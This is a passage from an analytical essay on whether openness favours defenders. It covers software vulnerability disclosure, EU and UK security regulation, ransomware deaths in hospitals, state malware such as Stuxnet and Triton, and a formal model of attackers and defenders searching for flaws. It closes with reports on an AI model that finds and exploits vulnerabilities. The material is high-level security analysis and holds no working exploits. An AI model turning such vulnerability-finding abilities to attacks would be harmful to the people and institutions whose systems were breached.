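To estimate p, Rescorla used a public NIST database to study how fast people found flaws in software of different ages. If researchers were using up a limited supply of flaws, discoveries in a given version of a program should become rarer over time, and a flaw that one person had found would probably have been found by someone else before long. He found only weak evidence of such a decline. When he grouped flaws by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. His most favorable estimate was that the supply halved about every two and a half years, and he could not rule out that it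 was holding steady. In that case the chance that an attacker would find any particular flaw would be close to zero, and publishing it would only add break-ins.

Rescorla thought delay had value even if attackers eventually found every flaw, since people generally prefer a loss later to the same loss now. Using discount rates of 3 to 12 percent a year, he calculated that discovery by an attacker would have to be 12 to 52 percent more harmful than discovery by a friendly researcher to justify publishing today. He doubted that it was. Secret attacks tended to be discovered within about a month, by one estimate, while many machines stayed unpatched long after an announcement.

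The big Windows worms fit this picture well, because they used flaws that were already public. Rescorla also mentioned persistent rumors that attackers took patches apart to find the flaws being fixed. If the rumors were true, even a patch released without an announcement reveals the flaw to attackers.

### Objections to Rescorla

Much depends on how often attackers find the same flaws as researchers. One reader, Thor Simon, objected on a mailing list that in his experience other people were quite likely to find the bugs he found. Rescorla (2004) agreed in his reply that the question was open and needed more study.

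In 2017 RAND estimated that outsiders found about 6 percent of a collection of secret zero-days within a year. Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris used records of flaws in browsers and other widely used software, and estimated that 15 to 20 percent were found at least twice within a year. The flaws RAND studied were probably harder to find, because they belonged to people who made attack tools. If p, the chance of rediscovery, is 6 percent, secret attacks would need to do almost 16 times as much damage as public ones to justify disclosure. If it is 20 percent, they would need to do four times as much. These figures cover one year, and the chance of rediscovery grows the longer a flaw stays open.

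Dan Geer, another security expert, suggested a way to estimate how many flaws remain in a program, and readers of Schneier's blog discussed it under *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015). Several teams would examine the same program independently, and the overlap between their findings would indicate the total. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. If two teams each find 50 flaws and 25 are the same, the program probably has about 100, and fixing the 75 they found is a big improvement. If only one is the same, there may be 2,500. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, so it tends to underestimate the total. One reader added that even if the number of flaws were vast, patching would still help if attackers and defenders tended to find the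 same ones.

On the Bugtraq mailing list, Franz, in *Paper announcement*, objected that one major flaw can do as much damage as thousands or even millions of minor ones, so counting them equally is misleading. Rescorla had repeated his analysis with only the severe flaws and found that, if anything, they ran out more slowly. This answers the objection about discovery rates but not about damage, because a single flaw that makes a worm like Slammer possible could do more damage than all the others in the database combined.

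Another subscriber, Seifried (2004), argued that the question made little practical difference because attackers and their sponsors would keep looking for flaws anyway. Rescorla's model already allows for this through p. Adam Shostack raised a more practical objection on Shostack + Friends Blog (2005). He praised Rescorla's work but thought the available ways of blocking disclosure were worse than the problem they were meant to solve.

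The leak of an American secret supports Shostack and Schneier. The National Security Agency found a serious flaw in Windows and for years used it for spying instead of reporting it. After losing control of its attack tool, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool the following month, and both WannaCry and NotPetya used it. Rescorla's formula includes only the chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently. If someone can also steal the information, silence is riskier than p implies, especially if the holder has already turned the flaw into a working weapon.

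Still, Rescorla noted the importance of automatic patching, which Kurzweil had left out. Disclosure would look better if more people used it, he wrote, because publishing flaws would then lead to fewer break-ins. Microsoft began steering ordinary Windows users toward automatic updates that same year. If Rescorla was right, automatic updates made open knowledge about flaws more useful to defenders, and their use was still spreading when Kurzweil credited openness with the defenders' success.

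### When openness favors the defender

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), the law professor Peter Swire, formerly the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, asks why programmers distrust secrecy while soldiers depend on it. He begins with the example of a pit covered by leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but if he survives, or a companion sees him fall, the next one walks around it. Hiding a defense therefore works best against an attacker who gets only one try and cannot tell anyone what he learned.

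Conditions are rarely this favorable to secrecy in software. An attacker can buy a copy of a popular program, attack it thousands of times at home and post the results on the Internet. The owner of the pit could dig a new one elsewhere each week, but a company cannot easily redesign a program that millions of people use. Swire thought secrecy still made sense for surveillance, because a burglar does not learn where a hidden camera is by being filmed.

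In 2004 Swire turned this into a model that sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki summarizes the model in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*.

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps defenders a lot | Open source: openness improves security | Information sharing: both the benefits and the risks are large |
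| Helps defenders little | Public domain: disclosure makes little difference | Military: secrecy improves security |

The effect of disclosing a flaw can change once a patch is available. Before then, publishing the details may help attackers a great deal, while most users can do nothing except switch the program off. Once a patch is ready, users need to hear about it, and attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch anyway.

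The need for public disclosure also depends on who the defenders are. An army knows its own soldiers and can order them to change a procedure without telling the public. A software maker may have millions of customers whom it cannot identify or command, so it cannot warn them all without also warning the attackers.

Dave Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, extended the argument about repeated attacks, claiming that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker has only occasional access. His exception matters more now that companies run much of their software on their own servers and never hand out copies.

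Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* disputes that programmers reject secrecy. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, cryptographers assume that the enemy knows the method and keep only a numerical key secret. A key is a good secret because its owner can change it quickly after a leak and calculate how long it would take to guess. The navy hides a troopship's route only because a ship has no equivalent of a key.

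Judging by these arguments, openness favors defense in software when attackers would probably discover the flaw anyway, defenders can fix it, the fix reaches most machines before many attackers can exploit the flaw, and the damage in the meantime is bearable. Where these conditions held, Kurzweil was right that restricting knowledge would have slowed defenders more than attackers. The success of open disclosure in software is little guide to discoveries that have no patch, which may include a method for making a germ more dangerous.

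The usual practice in software was also less open than Kurzweil suggested. Rescorla observed in 2004 that researchers no longer commonly published a flaw before its patch was ready. Today many report the flaw privately and give the maker a deadline to fix it, often 90 days. Antivirus researchers were even more secretive about viruses, and usually shared samples only with people they trusted. Even this successful defense depended on keeping flaws secret for a short time and restricting access to working viruses for a long time.

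### How unregulated the industry was

Kurzweil's claim about the lack of certification was broadly true of word processors and web browsers in 2005, but not of all software. American regulators already reviewed the software in airliners and patient monitors, two of his examples of where a virus might kill. Unregulated software was mostly the kind whose mistakes were least likely to be fatal, so its record is weak evidence for leaving more dangerous products unregulated.

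Some existing law also discouraged openness. Swire complained in 2001 that American copyright law strictly limited publicizing flaws in some security products, and that its exception for security research was much too narrow. Researchers had to worry about lawsuits while doing the work that Kurzweil thought had kept viruses under control.

Leaving companies unregulated also does not ensure that they will be open. Swire expected both firms with monopoly power and government agencies to hide more about their systems than was good for society. A rule that forces firms to share what they know would increase both regulation and openness. Policymakers may therefore have to choose between openness and the absence of regulation, although Premise 3 assumes that the two go together.

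### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) ended the situation Kurzweil described, at least for products sold in Europe. It covers programs and devices that connect to other devices or networks, from operating systems to baby monitors. From December 2027, manufacturers must meet basic security requirements before selling such a product and handle its vulnerabilities throughout a support period. The act does not require programmers to be licensed, and it exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

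The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are using, as well as severe security incidents. According to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, a final report is due no later than 14 days after a patch or other remedy is available.

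The report goes to a national response team and normally to ENISA at the same time. The national team passes it on to the teams in other EU countries where the product is on sale. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, if necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

Supporters can argue that the act corrects two market failures. Buyers usually can't tell a secure camera from an insecure one, so a maker that spends more on security may lose sales to a cheaper rival. When criminals hijack an insecure camera, the victim is often someone other than its owner or maker. In 2016 the Mirai botnet took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices, largely by trying standard passwords. Attackers then used the devices to flood other companies' systems with traffic, which made major websites unreachable for hours. Most owners never noticed, and the makers had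 little reason to care. The act's preamble similarly cites widespread vulnerabilities, inconsistent security updates, and users who lack the information to choose safer products.

Microsoft's history supports both sides of this argument. The company improved Windows in 2004 without any law like this one, after worms had embarrassed it and annoyed its customers. Market pressure can therefore correct a firm that has a famous name and a way to update its products. But Microsoft had already sold Windows for years with the firewall turned off, and market pressure hadn't stopped it. A little-known camera maker faces much less of that pressure.

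Critics say the act hinders defenders. In 2023, while it was still a draft, dozens of experts (56, according to the digital rights group EFF) signed an open letter, R Street's *Coalition letter urging reconsideration of the vulnerability disclosure requirements*. They objected to the requirement to tell government agencies about unpatched flaws within 24 hours, because dozens of agencies would then have access to an up-to-date list of them. EFF also warned that governments might add the flaws to their own offensive arsenals. This worry is reasonable, because attackers used the NSA's stolen tool in two of the most expensive attacks on record.

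The final act includes some protection against leaks. In exceptional circumstances, a national team can delay passing on a report, and ENISA may at first receive only general information. The rules for the reporting system must limit details of unpatched flaws to people who need to know them. Reporting a flaw does not by itself increase the manufacturer's legal liability. Even with these provisions, a system that holds such reports will still attract attackers.

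Rescorla's argument does not count strongly against the reporting duty. He was concerned with flaws that attackers might never find, but the duty applies only once attackers are exploiting a flaw. He accepted that disclosure at that point has an immediate benefit as well as a drawback. The first reports also go to response teams rather than the public, so they are closer to Swire's cases of information sharing than to open publication.

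The paperwork is a burden, though probably not a large one so far. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, noted that manufacturers had to enter each report through a web form because the platform's first version could not accept reports from their software. A manufacturer that picks the wrong national team may have to submit the report again. A small company must do this work while it is also looking for a fix. Organizations that support open-source projects don't have to report until December 2027.

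The product rules may slow some defenders more. Firewalls, for example, will need an outside assessment before sale, so a new company with a better one may take longer to reach customers. But manufacturers can release ordinary security patches without anyone's approval. Europe has kept this freedom, which Kurzweil valued most, while regulating almost everything around it. If defense worked because patches came quickly, the act leaves the important part of premise 3 in place.

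No one can yet tell from results which view of the act is correct. The reporting duties have applied for less than three months, and the main product requirements are still a year away. ENISA's first report on trends in manufacturers' submissions is due by September 2028. Even then, the number of submissions will be a poor measure by itself, because it could rise when attacks increase or when companies become more honest. A better test would be whether manufacturers patch flaws sooner after attackers start using them, and whether fewer customers suffer break-ins before the patch.

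## Whether a deadlier threat meets a stronger defense

Computer break-ins that happen before a patch rarely kill anyone, but an engineered germ might. Kurzweil answered with premise 4, that fewer people would be willing to make a deadlier replicator and that the defense against it would be stronger. In 2000 there was little evidence for or against either claim. Since then, criminals have disabled computers at hundreds of hospitals, and governments have used malware to wreck machinery.

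### Whether authors hold back

Authentium's *The (Criminal) Singularity is Near* (2007), a post on the antivirus firm's blog, called Kurzweil's view of virus authors naive. The blogger, who otherwise admired Kurzweil's book, thought Kurzweil was describing virus authors from fifteen years earlier, who were typically students with no wish to hurt anyone. By 2007 criminal gangs had taken over virus writing. The blogger predicted that the gangs would soon aim "hostageware" at medical and military equipment and infrastructure, and would care no more about human life than drug lords do.

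Hostageware is now called ransomware, and the prediction was right about hospitals. The University of Minnesota reports 374 ransomware attacks on American health care providers from 2016 to 2021. The yearly number rose from 43 to 91, and 44 percent of the attacks disrupted care. A hospital that can't treat patients safely has a strong reason to pay quickly. *Hacked to Pieces*, a working paper on hospital attacks by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, cites documents showing that the Trickbot gang set out to target health care during the COVID-19 pandemic.

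The post was less accurate about medical devices. It described a terrorist paying for access to the device that kept a world leader alive. Later in 2007, Vice President Dick Cheney's doctor had the wireless function of Cheney's new heart device turned off to prevent such an attack, as Cheney revealed in 2013. No such killing is publicly known. Gangs mostly lock a hospital's ordinary computers, which hold its records, scans and test results.

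Some gangs did show the scruples that Kurzweil expected. In March 2020, the gangs Maze and DoppelPaymer promised to spare hospitals during the pandemic. That September, attackers using DoppelPaymer's software locked the systems of the university hospital in Düsseldorf, though they had apparently meant to hit the university. They handed over the decryption key for free when police told them that patients were in danger. Another gang, LockBit, apologized in 2022 for an attack on a children's hospital in Toronto and gave it the key.

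But these scruples depended on circumstances. The BlackCat gang had a rule against attacking hospitals and withdrew it in December 2023, after police seized its website. Two months later it attacked Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical payments. Gangs may also have spared hospitals partly to avoid police attention. If so, they were responding to the threat of a strong reaction, which supports Kurzweil's second claim more than his first.

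Kurzweil's claim is much better supported if it concerns people who want to kill. Attacks designed to kill have been very rare, even though thousands of people have had the skills to break into a hospital. Ransomware gangs want money and gain none from a death, but many have been willing to put patients at risk to get a ransom. A dangerous replicator could also come from people like this, or from someone who, like Robert Morris, misjudges how fast it will spread.

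### How many patients have died

The best-documented death followed an attack in June 2024 on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals in London. The attack disrupted five hospital trusts, delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, and cost Synnovis an estimated £32.7 million, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience* (2025). One patient died unexpectedly at King's College Hospital. The Independent reported that the trust's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result caused by the attack.

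Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) describes this as the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death. German prosecutors had investigated the death of a woman taken by ambulance to a more distant hospital during the Düsseldorf attack, but could not show that the delay had killed her. Seriously ill patients often die anyway, so a single death is hard to attribute to a computer failure. The Independent also reported that the Synnovis attack harmed 170 patients. Qilin, the gang responsible, told the BBC it was sorry for the people who suffered but did not accept the blame.

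Comparing death rates across many hospitals avoids the problem of individual cases. The published version of *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) used records from Medicare, the American public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. It studied patients who were already in the hospital when staff discovered the attack. These patients had not knowingly chosen an attacked hospital, and the hospital could not have turned them away because of the attack.

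Such patients can't be compared directly with those who left before the attack, because patients still in bed on any given day tend to be sicker. The researchers estimated the attack's effect by measuring the difference between the two groups at the attacked hospitals and subtracting the same difference at similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state. They made a second comparison with hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later.

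In the first comparison, the chance of dying in the hospital rose by 1.27 percentage points, from a base of 3.74 percent. In the second, it rose by 1.40 points from 3.64 percent. These are relative increases of 34 and 38 percent, or about one additional death for every 75 patients. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent interval for the first estimate of about 0.4 to 2.1 points. Neprash and colleagues included 148 attacked hospitals in their comparison, and the result did not depend on the two largest attacks.

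In the working paper, the first estimate was only 0.77 points, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance 7 percent of the time. That version used a broader group of comparison hospitals, so the size of the effect depends somewhat on which hospitals are compared. McGlave and colleagues also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days, which is a reason for caution. If an attack only delayed some dying patients' discharge, more of them would die in the hospital without any increase in total deaths. A real increase in deaths is still the more likely explanation, because hospitals lose access to drug records and scans during an attack, and the working paper's estimates were larger for attacks that visibly disrupted care.

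Hospitals hit by ransomware treated 17 to 24 percent fewer patients in the first week, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Neighboring hospitals took in most of the patients who went elsewhere, and Neprash and colleagues found no clear increase in deaths among patients already admitted to those neighboring hospitals. That finding may not capture the effect on emergency patients. Doctors in San Diego studied people who had a cardiac arrest outside a hospital and were taken to either of two emergency departments near hospitals under attack in 2021. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 to 4.5 percent, though the group was small.

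ThreatDown's *Ransomware increases hospital deaths significantly* quotes the researchers' earlier estimate that attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That is an average of less than one death for each of the 74 hospital attacks in the working paper. The true total is higher, because the estimate leaves out younger patients and those in private Medicare plans. Malware has therefore probably killed dozens of people or more, so it does more than destroy files. But this number is tiny compared with the millions who could die in the plagues Joy worried about.

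### Stuxnet and other state attacks

Kurzweil wrote about virus authors as individuals with consciences, but a government can assign a team to the work and treat the damage as policy. The clearest case is Stuxnet, a worm that a Belarusian security firm discovered in June 2010. It targeted Iran's plant at Natanz, where centrifuges enriched uranium. The plant's control network had no connection to the Internet, but the worm could reach it on USB sticks. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around that time. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted it.

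Stuxnet contradicts Joy's assumption that a runaway program can at worst disable a machine or a network. It was a true replicator, it did physical damage, and it got past the kind of isolation that Cohen had considered the only provably safe policy. It also spread beyond its target and had infected about 100,000 computers by September 2010. On nearly all of them it did nothing harmful, because its developers had programmed it to act only on equipment arranged like that at Natanz. They had also programmed it to stop spreading after a date in June 2012.

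Kurzweil could reasonably cite these limits as evidence of restraint. The governments behind Stuxnet wanted to delay a weapons program, and a worm that damaged power stations around the world would have hurt their own citizens. But they accepted that Stuxnet might spread, and put far more skill into it than an ordinary virus writer could. It used four zero-days in Windows, when most worms had used none.

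Other state attacks came closer to killing people. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In 2017 malware known as Triton interfered with the emergency system that shuts down a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia to prevent fires, explosions and releases of toxic gas. The attackers made a mistake that caused a harmless shutdown and exposed the malware. The United States later imposed sanctions on a Russian government institute that it linked to Triton.

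Nobody died in the Triton attack, and investigators could not be certain what the attackers planned to do next. But the possibility of an explosion evidently did not deter them from tampering with that equipment. Premise 4 may therefore be right about the number of willing attackers but wrong about the danger they pose. If fear of killing people deters amateurs but not states, there will be fewer attempts, but each will be more likely to succeed.

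### How strong the response has been

Kurzweil's second claim implies that protection should improve when malware becomes deadly. Hospitals are a partial test, because they face a threat that kills some people but could not kill on a large scale.

The United States has been slow to respond. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed the first major update to its health care security rule in more than a decade. The update would require hospitals to encrypt patient data, use a second proof of identity at login, divide up their networks so that an intruder cannot move freely, and test their defenses every year. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that the department received nearly 5,000 comments and that more than 100 health systems and other organizations asked it to withdraw the proposal. The department had planned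 a final version for May 2026. The government now lists the rule as a "long-term action" and projects that it will be final in July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026).

Voluntary guidance has also slowed. A 2015 law required the department to develop security practices for health care organizations and update them regularly. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) points out that the program has published nothing new since 2024 and last updated its main guide in 2023. The association represents makers of health record software and has objected to parts of the proposed rule, but its complaint about the program is easy to check, and it wants the government to invest more in the program.

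Cost explains much of the opposition. The department estimated that the rule would cost about $9 billion in the first year and roughly $6 billion in each of the next four, according to Coalfire's *The HIPAA Security Rule update is delayed to July 2027*. If attacks killed 100 patients a year, far more than the Medicare estimate, and the rule prevented all of these deaths, each life saved would cost $60 million at $6 billion a year. American agencies normally value a life at around $13 million when they judge regulations. Hospitals can doubt that the rule is worth the money without being callous, though it may be, because it would also prevent data theft and lost business.

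Extra security may also harm patients. Researchers at Vanderbilt University studied death rates at more than 3,000 hospitals, about a tenth of which had suffered a data breach. Heart patients died more often in the months and years after a breach, and Krebs on Security (2019) reported that the researchers blamed the security measures that followed. A doctor who needs more steps to log in may order a test a few minutes later. The researchers did not know which measures each hospital had adopted, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

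The United States acted faster on pipelines and medical devices. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a line that carried almost half of the East Coast's fuel. Nobody died, but drivers waited in long lines for gasoline. Within three weeks of the attack, the government issued its first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines. A December 2022 law requires makers of new medical devices that can connect to the Internet to plan for security problems and supply patches. This is an improvement, although hospitals keep many older devices in use for years.

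Britain has reacted more directly to a death. Seventeen months after the Synnovis attack, the government introduced a bill that would require about 1,000 service providers to strengthen their security. Digital Health's *Cyber Security Bill introduced to Parliament to help protect NHS* (2025) describes it as an attempt to prevent similar attacks. The bill had reached the House of Lords by the autumn of 2026. NCC Group, in *What the Cyber Security & Resilience Bill means for organisations today*, expects it to become law in early 2027, more than two and a half years after the attack.

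On 3 December 2026, the British government announced in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world* (Cabinet Office, 2026) that it would also ban schools, councils and hospitals from paying ransoms. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reported that the ban would extend to operators of critical infrastructure. The government dropped an earlier plan to require victims to get a license before paying. If criminals believe that hospitals cannot pay, they have less reason to attack them. But a hospital that cannot restore its own systems would lose its last quick way to get them back, and gangs might test whether the government would enforce the ban while patients are at risk.

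Hospitals in the United States were still turning ambulances away in the autumn of 2026. The University of New Mexico's health system did so in October after a cybersecurity incident and canceled appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to the Associated Press' *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026). Topping (2026) reported in *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* that a smaller hospital diverted ambulances in November during an outage, which officials had not confirmed was a cyberattack. Nothing in the record resembles the effort "hundreds of times more intense" that Kurzweil predicted in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, although two incidents do not prove that hospital security failed to improve.

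He could answer that he meant threats that kill on a large scale, and that a few dozen deaths were never going to provoke such an effort. This is fair, and the hospital cases do suggest that governments respond to harm they have seen. But that response would come too late if the first successful attack killed a million people. Governments do sometimes prepare for disasters that have never happened, such as a nuclear war, so it is possible to build a strong defense in advance. However, Premise 4 assumes the danger itself would produce one, and the delays over hospital security are evidence against relying on that.

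### What fewer attempts and better defenses must achieve

Even if both of Kurzweil's claims are true, the defense may not be good enough. Suppose 10,000 people can make a certain replicator, and 99 percent of them would refuse to release it if it could kill. That leaves 100 who would. If each of them makes one attempt, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting past the defense, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

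This would be an excellent result against computer viruses, because defenders would stop 99 attacks out of 100 on average and clean up after the other one. The same defense would probably not prevent a catastrophe if the attacks used a replicator that could kill millions of people. The table below gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds for different numbers of attempts, and how good the defense must be to keep that chance at 1 percent.

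| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if each has a 1% chance | Chance per attempt that would keep the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 9.6% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 63% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | about 1 in 100,000 |

Without a better defense, reducing 100 attempts to one would require 99.99 percent of the 10,000 people to refuse. Kurzweil's "vast majority" of authors is therefore too vague to settle the matter. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If many attackers used the same method, one good countermeasure might stop them all, or a single gap might let them all through.

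The required improvement is even larger if the aim is to keep the expected number of deaths from rising. This number equals the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the deaths per success. If a successful attack kills a million people instead of one, the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success must fall by a factor of a million. Suppose that the fear of killing reduces attempts by a factor of 100, and that an effort 300 times as intense makes each attempt 300 times less likely to succeed. These assumptions are generous, because extra effort usually brings smaller and smaller gains. The expected number of successful attacks then falls by a factor of 30,000, but the expected number of deaths is still about 33 times as high as before.

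Kurzweil might object that a quick response could contain an outbreak after it starts, as antivirus firms often did. Each successful attack would then kill fewer people, which would make defense easier. People may also accept a higher expected loss from a technology that saves many lives, as they accept losses from computer crime. But defenses would still have to improve enormously to handle a much more dangerous replicator, and Kurzweil gave no reason to think they would improve in proportion to the danger.

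Software defenders also learned from failures that society could survive, such as the Windows worms and the CrowdStrike outage. Defenders against a catastrophic replicator would have to learn mostly from exercises, failed attacks and milder threats. They could learn a great deal this way, but they couldn't easily tell whether a defense was good enough. Even if 100 attacks in a row failed, each attack's chance of success might still be as high as 3 percent, because a defense that weak would stop all 100 about one time in 20. To show with the same confidence, from experience alone, that the chance was below 1 in 10,000, defenders would need to see about 30,000 attacks fail in a row.

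This creates a difficulty within premise 4. The fewer people are willing to attack, the less practice the defenders get, and the longer a weak defense can look like a strong one. Reducing the number of attempts still lowers the risk, even if nobody knows how good the defense is. In the table, going from 100 attempts to 10 cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 63 percent to less than 10 percent with no improvement in the defense. Criminal law and narrow bans on dangerous practices can both reduce the number of attempts. A broad ban could too, but if Kurzweil was right that it would drive the work underground and weaken the defenders, each remaining attempt would be more likely to succeed. If a ban reduced attempts from 100 to 10 but raised each attempt's chance of success from 1 to 10 percent, the overall risk would be about 65 percent, slightly higher than before.

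## AI that finds software flaws, and which side gains

AI changes both how many attacks on software are attempted and how likely each one is to succeed. A criminal with a capable AI model can try to break into more companies, while a defender with a similar model can remove the flaws the criminal would have used. The evidence for premise 1, that the damage is small compared with the benefit of computing, comes from a period when people did most of the searching for flaws and could examine only a small part of the world's software. Whether the premise still holds depends on which side gains more when searching takes little effort.

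### A model of the search for flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding vulnerabilities. In their model, a system has N flaws. The attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, in units chosen so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. The expected number of zero-days is:

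min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed N. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker expects 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 zero-days. The table shows the results for higher levels of effort, along with the effort an attacker needs to expect one zero-day.

| Defender's effort | Zero-days if the attacker makes the same effort | Attacker's effort needed for one zero-day |
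|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | impossible |

Growth in search effort helps the attacker at first, because two people who each search a small part of a large program rarely find the same flaws. Later it helps the defender, because few flaws are left to find and the defender already knows about most of those the attacker finds. The offense-defense balance shifts in the same way. To find one zero-day, an attacker needs 63 percent of the defender's effort when that effort is 2, 40 percent when it is 5, and 63 percent again when it is 8.

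Garfinkel and Dafoe did not expect every kind of conflict to shift to favor the defender. A warship probably can't surround itself with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way, so they thought adding missiles on both sides would only help the attacker. Software is more promising for defenders because a program has a limited number of flaws, and a defender could in principle find them all.

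For simplicity, the model assumes that the attacker's discoveries are unrelated to the defender's, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws remain. It also treats a flaw that both sides have found as harmless, as if the defender repaired every flaw as soon as they found it and every user installed the repair at once.

The first assumption may be too pessimistic about AI, because attackers and defenders who use similar AI models may well find similar flaws. If each side independently finds five of the ten flaws, the attacker gets 2.5 zero-days on average, but gets none if both sides find the same five. Rescorla doubted that two people would often find the same flaw, but he was writing when people searched in different ways and found only a small share of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that overlapping discoveries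 would favor the defender, and that neither overlap nor diminishing returns would remove the basic pattern.

The assumption that nobody adds new flaws is too optimistic, since companies change their software all the time. A defender who has found all ten flaws in this month's version may face three more next month. The defender then has to keep finding flaws faster than programmers create them, which is harder than searching a finished program once.

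### When repairs fall behind

Suppose the defender finds all ten flaws but fixes only five. An attacker who also finds all ten can still use the other five, whereas in the original model the attacker would have none. These five are not zero-days, because the defender knows about them, but they work just as well for breaking in.

A small change to the formula shows how much this matters. If the defender fixes a share f of the flaws found, the number of usable flaws in the attacker's hands is:

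min(N, A) × (N − f × min(N, D)) / N

If the defender fixes half the flaws it finds (f = 0.5), equal efforts of 2, 5, 8 and 10 leave the attacker with 1.8, 3.75, 4.8 and 5 usable flaws, so more searching by both sides never helps the defender. In general, more searching starts to help the defender once each side's effort passes N/(2f), where N is the total number of flaws. If f is one half or less, the flaws run out before that happens. If the defender fixes 90 percent, the number of usable flaws starts to fall at an effort of about 5.6, and the attacker has only one left once both sides have found every flaw.

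Real defenders can do somewhat better than this by fixing the most dangerous flaws first. But the calculation shows that if repairs don't keep up, AI could make software less safe even if it helps attackers and defenders equally in finding flaws.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from the public. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company worried the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic gave it to a group of technology and security firms so they could find and repair flaws in important software. This program, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in usage credits.

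Independent developer Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* that Claude Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In its announcement, quoted in Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic Claude Mythos trial closed to the public*, Anthropic said the work was urgent because defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI would probably advance substantially within months.

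In June 2026 the research organization Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on the AI model Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, which is a working way to use the flaw. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of them of exploit building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

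The improvement in finding flaws was harder to measure. At 21 major organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The startup AISLE reported that some small models that anyone can download could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized, though recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

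The result for curl, a widely used code library for transferring data, was much less dramatic. Its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Curl may have few flaws left, as the right-hand end of the Garfinkel and Dafoe curve would suggest, or Mythos Preview and the earlier tools may have missed the same flaws. If much stronger models also find almost nothing, the first explanation becomes more likely. But curl is one of the most carefully checked programs in the world, so even then we could infer little about an ordinary company's software.

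The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model too. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a step up from earlier models in a field that was already improving fast. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, while the other models failed every time. Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

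Improvements in AI's ability to build exploits mostly help attackers, because a defender can repair a flaw without exploiting it. Defenders can also use a working exploit to prove that a suspected flaw is real, which saves maintainers from investigating false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, organizations would need to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

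### Vulnerabilities and patches in 2026

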